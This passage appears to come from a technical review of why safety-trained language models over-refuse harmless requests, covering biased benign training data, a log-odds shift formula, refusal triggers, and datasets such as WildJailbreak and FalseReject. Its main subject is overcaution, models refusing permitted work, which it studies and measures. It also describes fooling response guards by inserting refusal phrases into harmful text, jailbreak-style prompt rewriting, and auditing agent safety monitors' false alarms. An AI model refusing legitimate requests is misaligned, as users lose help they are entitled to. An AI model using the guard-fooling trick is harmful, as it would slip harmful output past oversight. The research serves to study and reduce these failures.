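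The assumption that benign traffic stays fixed matters a great deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd also trained on spam from 2005 and tested on spam from 2007. The legitimate emails had changed too, from mostly Enron business correspondence to mail from a university server. The best method still beat the ordinary method, but it misclassified at least 25% of emails, compared with 0.6% for a classifier trained on labeled emails from 2007. A popular new film could similarly change a language model's benign traffic by inspiring thousands of innocent role-play requests. If both classes can change in any way, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

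Red-team prompts are also a problem because the method requires the old labels to represent the harmful requests in the old log. Red-teamers invent their prompts, so those prompts may not represent the harmful requests in any log.

### False alarms from agent monitors

Selection can also bias labeled examples of safe behavior. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an example involving AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with outside tools. A safety monitor reads the record of each task and raises an alarm if something looks dangerous. In four combinations of monitor and benchmark, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false. Overall, 239 of 510 flagged records were safe. False and genuine alarms were mixed throughout the range of the monitors' scores, so no cutoff could separate them.

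The aim is to put likely false alarms at the front of a reviewer's queue. For each combination, the learner has 40 records known to be safe and between 249 and 949 unlabeled alarms for training. The known-safe records are exactly those the monitor did not flag, so no false alarm could be among them. Weighting can't correct for a propensity of zero. A classifier trained to separate the known-safe records from the alarms would mostly learn to imitate the monitor. Developers who take benign training prompts from whatever their current guard lets through face the same problem, because those prompts include none of the guard's false alarms.

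Yan and colleagues first model the monitor's selection separately from safety. They train a classifier to tell known-safe records from alarms, and treat its boundary as the line between what the monitor accepts and what it flags. For each known-safe record, they find the nearest point on that boundary, keeping the task's features fixed. They then train the main model on a blend of the record's original score and its score at the boundary, giving the boundary score more weight when the record is close to the boundary. In effect, the main model compares alarms with safe behavior that the monitor almost flagged.

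They also protect uncertain alarms. Training normally pushes the score of every alarm below the scores of the safe records, as if all alarms were genuine. They give each alarm a protection weight q between 0 and 1 and multiply its loss by 1 − q. The weight is higher for alarms that the model already ranks as fairly safe or that lie near the selection boundary. A higher weight weakens the downward push on an alarm's score without labeling the alarm safe.

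Two further steps stabilize the ranking. A final model learns the order that three separately trained models broadly agree on, and the system then adjusts that order using groups of similar records.

The table compares several ways of ordering the 510 alarms. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is higher when false alarms come earlier in the queue. With a review budget of 5%, reviewers read 27 alarms. PULDA is the best of eight existing positive-unlabeled methods in the comparison, and it matches its predictions to the expected share of each class.

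| Order of review | Average AUPRC | False alarms among the first 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 0.49 | 13 |
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12 |
| SAR-EM | 0.541 | 12 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.577 | 14 |
| Small language model that judges each record again | 0.578 | 18 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 17 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.644 | 22.7 |

The new method finds 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA at this budget. SAR-EM barely improves on the monitor's own order, as expected when the propensity is zero. The one-class method, which uses only the 40 known-safe records, does better than six of the eight positive-unlabeled methods.

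The basic version has an AUPRC of 0.584. Adding the selection model and the protection weights raises it by 0.019, learning from three models adds 0.016, and the adjustment by groups adds 0.025. Less than a third of the improvement therefore comes from the selection model and the protection weights, the steps designed to correct the bias. Yan and colleagues added these two steps at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

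The total protection is also very small, at 1% to 2.4% of the alarms in each combination, or about nine of the 510, although 239 were false. The researchers say this total isn't an estimate of how many alarms are false. Multiplying the protection by eight lowered the AUPRC to 0.615, still above PULDA's score.

The AUPRC rose from 0.593 with 10 known-safe records per combination to 0.665 with 80. Someone has to verify those records, and the system has to be fitted separately to each new batch of alarms, so it is better suited to periodic audits than to instant decisions.

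A larger test on another benchmark had 4,054 alarms, of which only 638 were false. With a budget to review 5% of the alarms, or about 200, the method found 94 false alarms and PULDA found 66. More than half of the alarms the method ranked first were therefore genuine. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide what people review first, and every alarm stays in force until someone has checked it.

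## How benign coverage moves the refusal boundary

Refusal training data includes both harmful and benign labels, but the benign prompts are rarely a random sample of legitimate user requests. This mismatch changes the learned probability of harm by a predictable amount, even if every label is correct.

### The log-odds shift

Let p_N again be the distribution of benign requests in real traffic, and let q be the distribution of benign prompts in the training set. The odds of harm for a request x are its chance of being harmful divided by its chance of being benign. In real traffic, they are

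odds(x) = π · p_P(x) / [(1 − π) · p_N(x)]

Suppose the training set has the same overall share of harmful prompts, π, and those prompts are representative. The only difference is then that q replaces p_N, which multiplies the odds by p_N(x)/q(x). In logarithms, the factor becomes a sum:

learned log-odds(x) = true log-odds(x) + log[p_N(x) / q(x)]

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule to derive a more general version that holds for any sample in which an example's chance of selection depends on its label and features.

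In the running example, 400 (4.08%) of the 9,800 benign requests have dangerous wording. Another 100 requests with that wording are harmful, so the true odds of harm are 100 to 400, a probability of 20%. Now suppose a developer trains on the 200 harmful requests and 9,800 generic instructions, of which only 0.1%, or about 10, have dangerous wording. The odds in the training data are then 100 to 10, so a classifier that fits the data learns a probability of 91%.

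| Dangerous wording in the benign training set | p_N/q | Learned probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 40.8% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 4.08% (as in traffic) | 1 | 20% |
| 1% | 4.1 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 408 | 99% |
| 0% | infinite | 100% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier starts to refuse these requests once their share of the benign training set falls to about a quarter of its true value. The first row shows the opposite error, where dangerous wording is ten times as common in the benign training set as in benign traffic and the classifier learns to treat that wording as almost safe.

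The developer needs about 390 more benign prompts with dangerous wording to restore the true odds. The developer can write them directly or collect another 390,000 generic instructions, of which only 0.1% have such wording. If training gives each class a fixed total weight, the extra generic instructions won't help, because the share of benign prompts with dangerous wording stays at 0.1%.

Safety mixtures also contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. If a fifth of the training prompts are harmful, the odds rise by a further factor of about 12. That factor is the same for every prompt, so the developer can cancel it by raising the threshold for refusal. No single threshold can cancel p_N(x)/q(x), because it varies between kinds of request. A threshold above 91% would let the nurse ask about lethal doses of morphine, but it would also let through well-covered kinds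 of request that really are harmful 80% or 90% of the time.

Fithian and Hastie skew their samples on purpose, because a benign example that resembles the harmful ones is often more informative than an obviously benign one. They choose the selection probabilities, so they can subtract the resulting shift afterward. A developer who takes benign prompts from a public collection doesn't know how large the shift is.

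The formula also assumes a model flexible enough to fit each kind of request separately. With a simpler model, a skewed sample can change the estimates for every kind of request. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model with a single oatmeal effect for everyone estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the full population, but cuts the odds by more than half when fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

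### Why a model refuses what it has never seen

The formula gives no answer for some prompts. A training set might contain no requests, harmful or benign, like "How to kill a python process", so the learned odds are zero divided by zero. A model will still tend to refuse such a prompt if the benign set doesn't cover that region of permitted requests, training doesn't penalize refusals there, and the model extends refusal from the harmful prompts to similar ones.

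*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a shortage similar to the one in general instruction collections. It occurs in data that trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The attack examples often contain phrases such as "ignore instructions", but few harmless examples contain similar words. A model can then lower its training loss by detecting the phrase instead of the threat. A model that does this will reject harmless text that contains the phrase and miss attacks that avoid it.

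The training loss covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't penalize a model for refusing other prompts. In an extreme case, López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on harmful political prompts alone, and its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

What a model does in the gap depends on how a lesson about one prompt carries over to another. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of a training step on the harmful prompt x as

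change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where x′ is any other prompt. K measures how far the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is large, a step that makes refusal of x more likely does the same for x′. They estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The value for harmful prompts and look-alikes was high at the start of refusal training and stayed high, so the training did little to pull the two groups apart.

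They then tried to lower K directly. Before refusal training, they added a stage that pushes the model's internal representations of 250 look-alikes away from those of 500 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 34% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench to answering 71%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B went from answering 59% of the benign prompts to 85%, but lost several points on some tests of general knowledge. These results support the idea that refusal spreads between similar prompts.

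One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with the log-odds formula. Adding look-alikes with ordinary answers to the refusal training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on OR-Bench only to 53%, and Llama-3-8B's score didn't change. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26% of the look-alikes in XSTest, which supplied the added prompts. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would have answered them. The look-alikes made up only about 1% of the training set, so the model may not have fitted them well. Researchers haven't settled the question. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies explain little about why models with correct training labels still refuse harmless queries.

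### Does the model answer by default?

One objection is that the two-class formula may exaggerate the problem. It doesn't account for the model's pretrained habit of answering, which should persist where the refusal data has gaps.

Fine-tuning also changes behavior that the training examples don't cover, because all prompts share the same parameters, so the objection fails. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed target responses, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses that the model writes itself. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar levels of skill on the new task, the model had lost much more of its earlier ability with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

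The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ. Reinforcement learning starts from responses the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward the developer's targets, even if they are far from its original outputs. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues built supervised targets as close as possible to the original model's outputs, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

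*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52. Both papers show that a model can lose default behavior without training on any example that contradicts it. Neither measured refusals, so they don't show that a model loses its willingness to answer in this way.

### Refusal triggers

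Xue and colleagues tested models' willingness to answer. They note that a harmful training prompt also contains harmless material. Their example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception makes the prompt harmful, but the phrases "create a video", "endorse my product" and "Can you help me" are harmless. Refusal training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing. The researchers call these parts refusal triggers.

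The researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrite the prompt, changing or removing only the harmful content. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then gave each rewritten prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it refused to answer. This check removes obvious failures, but GPT-4o could still miss subtle harm or delete too much context.

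GPT-4o also paraphrased each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action, level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. In the filing cabinet example, the level 3 paraphrase is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The main test model was Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that complies with most harmful requests. The table shows how often it refused the triggers and their paraphrases before and after supervised fine-tuning. In the last column, the loss on benign data had a weight of 0.8.

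| Prompt | Before training | Harmful data only | Harmful and benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The first row shows that the objection about defaults does not hold, at least for this model. The model answered more than 96% of the triggers before training and none of them afterward, although every training prompt was harmful and every trigger was harmless. Adding benign data only partly restored the answer rate.

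Refusals also fall as the paraphrases move away from the harmful prompts, as expected if refusal spreads by similarity. The pattern is less clear in Llama 2, which the researchers trained with a variant of the method that puts a short affirmative opening before each refusal. After training with benign data, Llama 2 refused 67% of the triggers and 32% of the level 3 prompts. Before this training, it refused 22% and 3%, so some of the difference was already there. Training raised refusals by 45 points for the triggers, 50 at level 1, 47 at level 2 and 29 at level 3, so only the loosest paraphrases had much protection.

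Xue and colleagues also compared the internal representations of triggers with those of test prompts from Koala, a collection of general conversations. The Koala prompts that Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered were. This is a correlation, but it shows the same pattern in prompts that nobody wrote to resemble the training data.

### Matched prompts against a generic collection

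If the triggers cause over-refusal, answering them in training should reduce it. Xue and colleagues built 248 benign training prompts from the triggers, paired them with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 prompts from Alpaca. These are the results for Llama3-Uncensored after supervised fine-tuning:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
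| **Benign prompts refused** | | | |
| Koala (general conversation) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Harmful prompts not refused** | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
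| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched prompts led to far fewer needless refusals on every benign test, but also to more missed harm on every harmful test. The paper claims that the method brings refusals below their level before training, but in its table all five refusal rates are higher than before, with Koala's up from 5% to 21%. The paper's overall averages don't follow its own definition either, so the individual tests are a better guide.

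If the Koala and SorryBench rates held in the running example, switching from Alpaca to the matched prompts would let through about 13 more of the 200 harmful requests and avoid about 3,500 needless refusals, or roughly 270 for each additional harmful request let through. That makes switching an easy choice for most topics, but a developer might still prefer the refusals for a few, such as biological weapons.

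Gupta and Tanwisuth's discriminability measure, d′, can help show how much of the improvement comes from better separation and how much from a looser threshold. For Koala and SorryBench together, d′ is 2.0 with Alpaca and 2.2 with the matched prompts, so most of the change there seems to come from a looser threshold. For JailbreakBench, whose two halves cover similar topics, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.7, counting the perfect refusal rate as 99.5% to keep the figure finite. The matched prompts therefore seem to have improved separation mainly near the boundary, where the log-odds formula predicts the largest benefit.

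The formula doesn't explain why the model refused school mathematics problems. Forbidden requests don't look like word problems, so the learned odds of harm should be close to zero however few word problems Alpaca contains. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" are alarming in a safety context and routine in database work, but that doesn't explain the mathematics result either. It seems more likely that this training run made the model refuse nearly everything.

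Lu and colleagues also trained with Alpaca, but their Llama-3-8B refused about 41% of hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.85% here. The comparison is rough because the starting models and training settings differed. Still, the 248 matched prompts may look better partly because Alpaca did unusually badly here.

The scoring adds more uncertainty because Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Without those phrases, a harmless reply to a harmful prompt counted as a successful attack, and an evasive reply to a benign prompt counted as an answer. A model that only stopped using those phrases would score better on benign prompts and worse on harmful ones, which is the pattern in the results. This can't explain the whole effect, because Alpaca and the matched prompts both came with helpful answers, but a judge that reads the whole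 response would give more reliable figures.

### Weaker effects under reinforcement learning

Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison using reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The choice of benign data then made little difference to refusals in ordinary conversation. Llama3-Uncensored refused 6.67% of Koala prompts after training with Alpaca and 4.44% after training with the matched prompts, compared with 5% before training. It refused no school mathematics problems in either case.

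The model still over-refused near the boundary. With Alpaca, it refused 98.48% of hard OR-Bench prompts and 67% of the benign half of JailbreakBench. The matched prompts lowered these figures to 57.09% and 18%, but the share of SorryBench prompts the model complied with rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

This fits what Shenfeld and colleagues found. If reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original behavior, the model should still answer prompts unlike anything harmful. It should refuse more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because learning to refuse the harmful prompts also raises the chance of refusing similar ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the explicit penalty alone could have had the same effect. A developer who checks only general conversation after reinforcement learning could miss nearly all of the over-refusal.

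The matches also had to be surprisingly close. When the researchers replaced the triggers with level 2 paraphrases in supervised fine-tuning, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, almost as high as with Alpaca. With level 3 paraphrases, they rose to 60.34%. Attack success on SorryBench was 3.46% with level 2 and 4.23% with level 3, both lower than with the original triggers. A level 2 paraphrase drops at most one element, so if the benefit faded gradually as similarity fell, the change would probably be smaller. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit really falls off this sharply.

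### Guards that trust a refusal phrase

Missing harmful examples cause the opposite error, where a guard labels harmful content safe. Guards that judge responses are often trained on safe examples from models that refuse and harmful examples from models without safety training. A phrase such as "I can't help with that" then appears almost only in responses labeled safe. The label is usually right, but a response can contain the phrase and still give harmful instructions.

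In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on refusals of harmful prompts in two widely used datasets. All 10,651 of these refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", and only 114 of 19,750 in GR-Train are labeled "harmful". A classifier that fits such data will learn that responses containing a refusal phrase are almost never harmful.

The researchers then added refusal phrases to harmful responses without changing the rest. This changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on WildGuardMix, from correct to wrong for 38% of the harmful responses in the test. Adding unrelated sentences did so for less than 1%. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

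Two guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset changed their verdicts on only 5% to 6% of harmful responses when a refusal phrase was added, hardly more than when unrelated sentences were added. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that go beyond plain refusals, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative, so a refusal phrase is less useful as a sign of safety. The guards' results are consistent with an effect of coverage, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

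Feng and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require retraining. They found a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut and suppressed them in seven guards. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

### Refusals that ignore the prompt

The shortcut is possible partly because refusals are so uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses.

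They suspected that a model learns a fixed refusal as a constant output, with little connection to the prompt. To test this, they trained a model to respond to harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a safe response written for each prompt. The model learned the fixed sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and produced it on new harmful prompts too, whether it was a refusal or irrelevant.

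The size of the first training update showed the same pattern. The gradient, which determines how much an example changes the parameters, had a magnitude of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for the responses written for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues call fixed refusals "outlier targets" because the original model gives them a low probability and they hardly vary with the prompt.

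Models also easily lose outlier targets during further training. After safety training with fixed refusals, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 42% of prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. Further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions raised this to 80%. When the safety training used safe responses written for each prompt, the same further training raised the rate from 35% to 61%.

A model can also learn to associate a constant output with a single word. Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 harmful prompts but added a stock refusal sentence only to the 51 or so responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. They tested harmless prompts containing that word. When the word was "shoot", the share of these prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while harmless prompts with "kill", "drug" or "steal" were hardly affected. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it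 also fell to 42% when the researchers chose a different word, so only a small part of the drop was specific to "money".

A fixed opening sentence can make a model answer fewer safe prompts even if the sentence isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation of why a request was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B answered 44% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 71% with the explanations alone. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening makes it easy for the model to choose a response from a superficial cue, while a specific explanation depends on more of the prompt.

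Zhang and colleagues found no such effect on over-refusal. Their model refused 9.2% of safe XSTest prompts after training with fixed refusals and 9.6% after training with responses written for each prompt. The difference in benign data may explain this. Kim and Kim used Alpaca, while Zhang and colleagues took both benign and harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset built for safety research. If the benign prompts in BeaverTails lie closer to the boundary, the model could no longer use a superficial cue to separate the two classes in training, and the wording of the refusal would matter less. The two teams also counted partial answers differently, so a single experiment that varies both the benign data and the refusal wording would be a better test.

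## Writing benign counterparts to forbidden prompts

A developer with few benign prompts near the refusal boundary can write more or have a language model write them. Published datasets use four kinds of benign prompt, which differ in how closely they follow the forbidden ones.

| Kind of benign data | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally different pairs | Take a forbidden prompt and change only what makes it harmful | "How do I forge my landlord's signature?" becomes "How do I check my landlord's signature?" |
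| Harmless prompts with dangerous wording | Put an alarming word in a safe setting | "How do I kill a stuck print job?" |
| Examples from written rules | List what the policy permits and generate prompts for each entry | "Why does soap making need lye?" |
| General benign data | Collect ordinary instructions | "Suggest a name for my bakery." |

The matched prompts that Xue and colleagues built from refusal triggers are close to the first kind.

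Pairing harmful prompts with benign ones changes the proportion of harmful prompts near the boundary. In the running example, 100 harmful requests have dangerous wording. If each gets one benign partner, and the training set has no other benign prompts with such wording, a model that can't tell the partners apart learns a 50% probability of harm. The figure in real traffic is 20%, so matching it would take four benign partners for each harmful request. But a pair also shows the model what distinguishes harmful from benign. Both signature questions mention the landlord, but only one asks for a forgery. Once a model uses that difference, the number of partners matters much less.

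Some harmful prompts can't have a useful partner. For the fraudster's email about the fake page, the benign partner would be the same sentence.

### WildJailbreak's four-way split

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, an early large dataset of this type, with 262,000 prompts and responses. The dataset divides prompts by whether they are harmful and by whether they look like jailbreaks.

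| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Written like a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote direct benign prompts that share keywords with unsafe ones or discuss sensitive topics harmlessly. The researchers then rewrote both harmful and benign prompts using tactics from real chat logs, such as coded language and invented scenarios. A rewritten benign prompt might use an elaborate role-play to ask why left-handed people face prejudice.

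They tested the four parts by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions plus different selections of the safety data.

| Safety data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful parts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

When trained without the benign parts, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, but its refusals of plainly worded XSTest prompts barely rose. General instructions rarely look like jailbreaks, so the format itself had probably become evidence of harm, as the log-odds formula predicts. But the jailbreak-style test prompts came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, so results could be worse on real users' odd prompts.

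### Permitted examples from written rules

A developer can start from the policy instead of from forbidden prompts. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a set of rules that lists both restricted and permitted content. They had a language model without harmlessness training generate prompts and responses for the listed categories. They then filtered out accidental refusals and varied the rest through translation, paraphrase and jailbreak techniques. They used this data to train two classifiers that guard Anthropic's models, one for prompts and one for responses.

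Their constitution for chemical weapons permits three groups of topics. The first is harmless chemistry, such as soap and cooking. The second is harmful requests outside chemistry, such as phishing, which other safeguards have to handle. The third is everyday topics, some of which reuse phrases from the forbidden list. The restricted stages of weapon making include scaling up production and developing release systems, so the permitted list includes scaling up farm production and developing release systems for a computer program.

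The permitted examples also helped the guards catch attacks. Including them improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, compared with training on the same harmful data and a fixed pool of benign conversations. The researchers set the guards' thresholds to keep false positives below a limit, so a guard that confuses harmful and benign examples needs a higher threshold and misses more attacks. Leaving out any one of the three groups also hurt performance, especially for the guard that checks responses.

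A prototype of the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, while the model without guards blocked 14%. Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted list between the two versions, but they also changed the restricted content, the amount of training data, the thresholds and the underlying model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the permitted list contributed.

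Despite the low average, errors were more common near the boundary. The guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the guards' limited understanding of chemistry, and larger guards made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. Thin coverage of advanced chemistry may also contribute, because much of the permitted chemistry is at a household or high school level.

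### A refusal boundary inside one topic

López-Ávila and colleagues studied a policy that forbids political propaganda, targeted manipulation and persuasion but permits factual questions about the same people and events. Their main test model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

A pipeline generated about 40,000 harmful prompts by dividing politics into subtopics, then specific aims, then requests from 38 invented personas. Qwen wrote its own refusals with an added instruction to refuse, and a guard model called WildGuard checked them. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts (8,009) produced no acceptable refusal. A standard pipeline would drop these prompts, even though they may be the most useful for training, leaving harmful data biased toward prompts the model already refuses easily. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79, or 0.20%.

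After four passes through the retried data, with no benign examples, the model refused far more of everything:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

Training on political prompts seemed to make the model safer on other topics, but a model that refuses three-quarters of harmless questions about how to shoot photos or kill computer processes will give few unsafe responses on any topic.

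### Two losses for two kinds of data

The next experiments added benign data and used a different loss for each class. For a harmful prompt x with refusal y, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the refusal becomes more likely:

loss on harmful data = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the model in training, and the sum covers each word yₜ of the refusal. For benign prompts, the loss is the forward KL divergence from the original model, p₀. At each position in an answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word v:

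loss on benign data = Σ p₀(v) · log[p₀(v) / p(v)]

The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the original model has a 2% probability of starting a refusal and a 98% probability of starting an answer. If training raises the refusal probability to 74%, the loss at that point is about 1.23. If training raises it only to 5%, the loss is about 0.01.

Benign data keeps the model close to its old behavior rather than teaching it to imitate a new answer. This protects prompts that the original model answered, but it can't repair refusals that were there before training, because the loss would preserve those too.

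### What the boundary pairs changed

López-Ávila and colleagues made boundary pairs by turning each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart on the same subject. In one pair, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, while the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. The researchers aimed for a clear difference in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in 40% and a mixture in the rest.

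They then added about 5,000 of the benign counterparts to a training set with 32,405 refusals from the single-attempt method. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the benign side and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful side. The model needlessly refused 443 fewer benign prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth's discriminability measure, d′, rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so the model got better at separating the two sides. The refusals in the training set outnumbered the benign counterparts by more than six to one, which suggests that the model was using a difference between the prompts and not only how many there were of each kind.

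The pattern held in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the pairs, it refused 82% of benign prompts and 85% of harmful ones, so its refusals barely distinguished the two. With the pairs, it refused 29% and 81%. But the pairs didn't reduce refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest. Qwen's rate stayed at 13.2%, and DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Pairs about politics evidently reduce mistaken refusals of political prompts, but not of unrelated safe prompts such as those about how to "kill a process".

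López-Ávila and colleagues wrote 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous wording, combining words such as "shoot" and "morphine" with safe settings such as competitive games and academic chemistry. Adding these prompts to the refusal data sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. Unsafe responses fell according to the paper's text, but rose from near zero according to a figure caption.

The source of the benign answers also seems to matter. López-Ávila and colleagues first used general prompts with answers from an outside dataset, then replaced those answers with ones Qwen had written. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. A plausible reason is that the KL loss compares the models on the text of each answer, and Qwen's own answers cover the text it is most likely to produce. However, the new answers had also passed a guard's check, which the outside answers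 had not. Adding this check to the answers in the boundary data made no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the improvement came from authorship rather than the check.

These are the results after 12 passes through the data, averaged over two runs with different random seeds, except for the original model:

| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Benign side of pairs refused | Unsafe responses on broader benchmarks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
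|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | – | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and Qwen's general answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals, outside general answers and benign counterparts | 74.8% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

With general benign data in the mixture, the model kept most of its political refusals but lost most of the improvement on other topics. That improvement had come mainly from over-refusal. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains on harmful prompts from many topics, did much better on those benchmarks, averaging 5.6% unsafe responses while refusing only 1.2% of safe XSTest prompts.

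Most of the study's runs used only one seed. In the three recipes with a second seed, XSTest refusals differed by up to 8 points between seeds, and refusals on the benign side of pairs differed by up to 6.5 points. The 29-point improvement from the benign counterparts is far larger than these differences. The 10-point improvement from Qwen's own answers is closer to them in size, although it was about 21 points in a second mixture. The study covers only politics, and several of its datasets differ in more than one way. WildGuard both filtered the training responses and judged the refusals, so its mistakes could affect both the training data and the measured refusals.

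### FalseReject's look-alikes and their answers

For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, across 44 categories. They extracted people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts. A generator model used these to write a prompt meant to look alarming but be harmless, and a discriminator model judged whether it was unsafe. In a simple form of model-guided selection, the prompt went forward only if at least one of four other models refused it. A final model then confirmed that it was harmless. If a prompt failed, the generator tried again with feedback.

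The answers in the training set explain that a prompt has a safe and an unsafe reading, respond fully to the safe one, and state the concern about the other. For the nurse's question about morphine, such an answer might explain how clinicians avoid an overdose and where someone in distress could get help.

The researchers fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples came either from Tulu-3, which covers many tasks, or from OpenThoughts, a collection of step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the shares of acceptable responses without and with FalseReject.

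| Model and general data | Hard benign prompts, OR-Bench | Benign prompts, FalseReject | Harmful prompts, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu-3 | 45% → 65% | 57% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu-3 | 53% → 77% | 66% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
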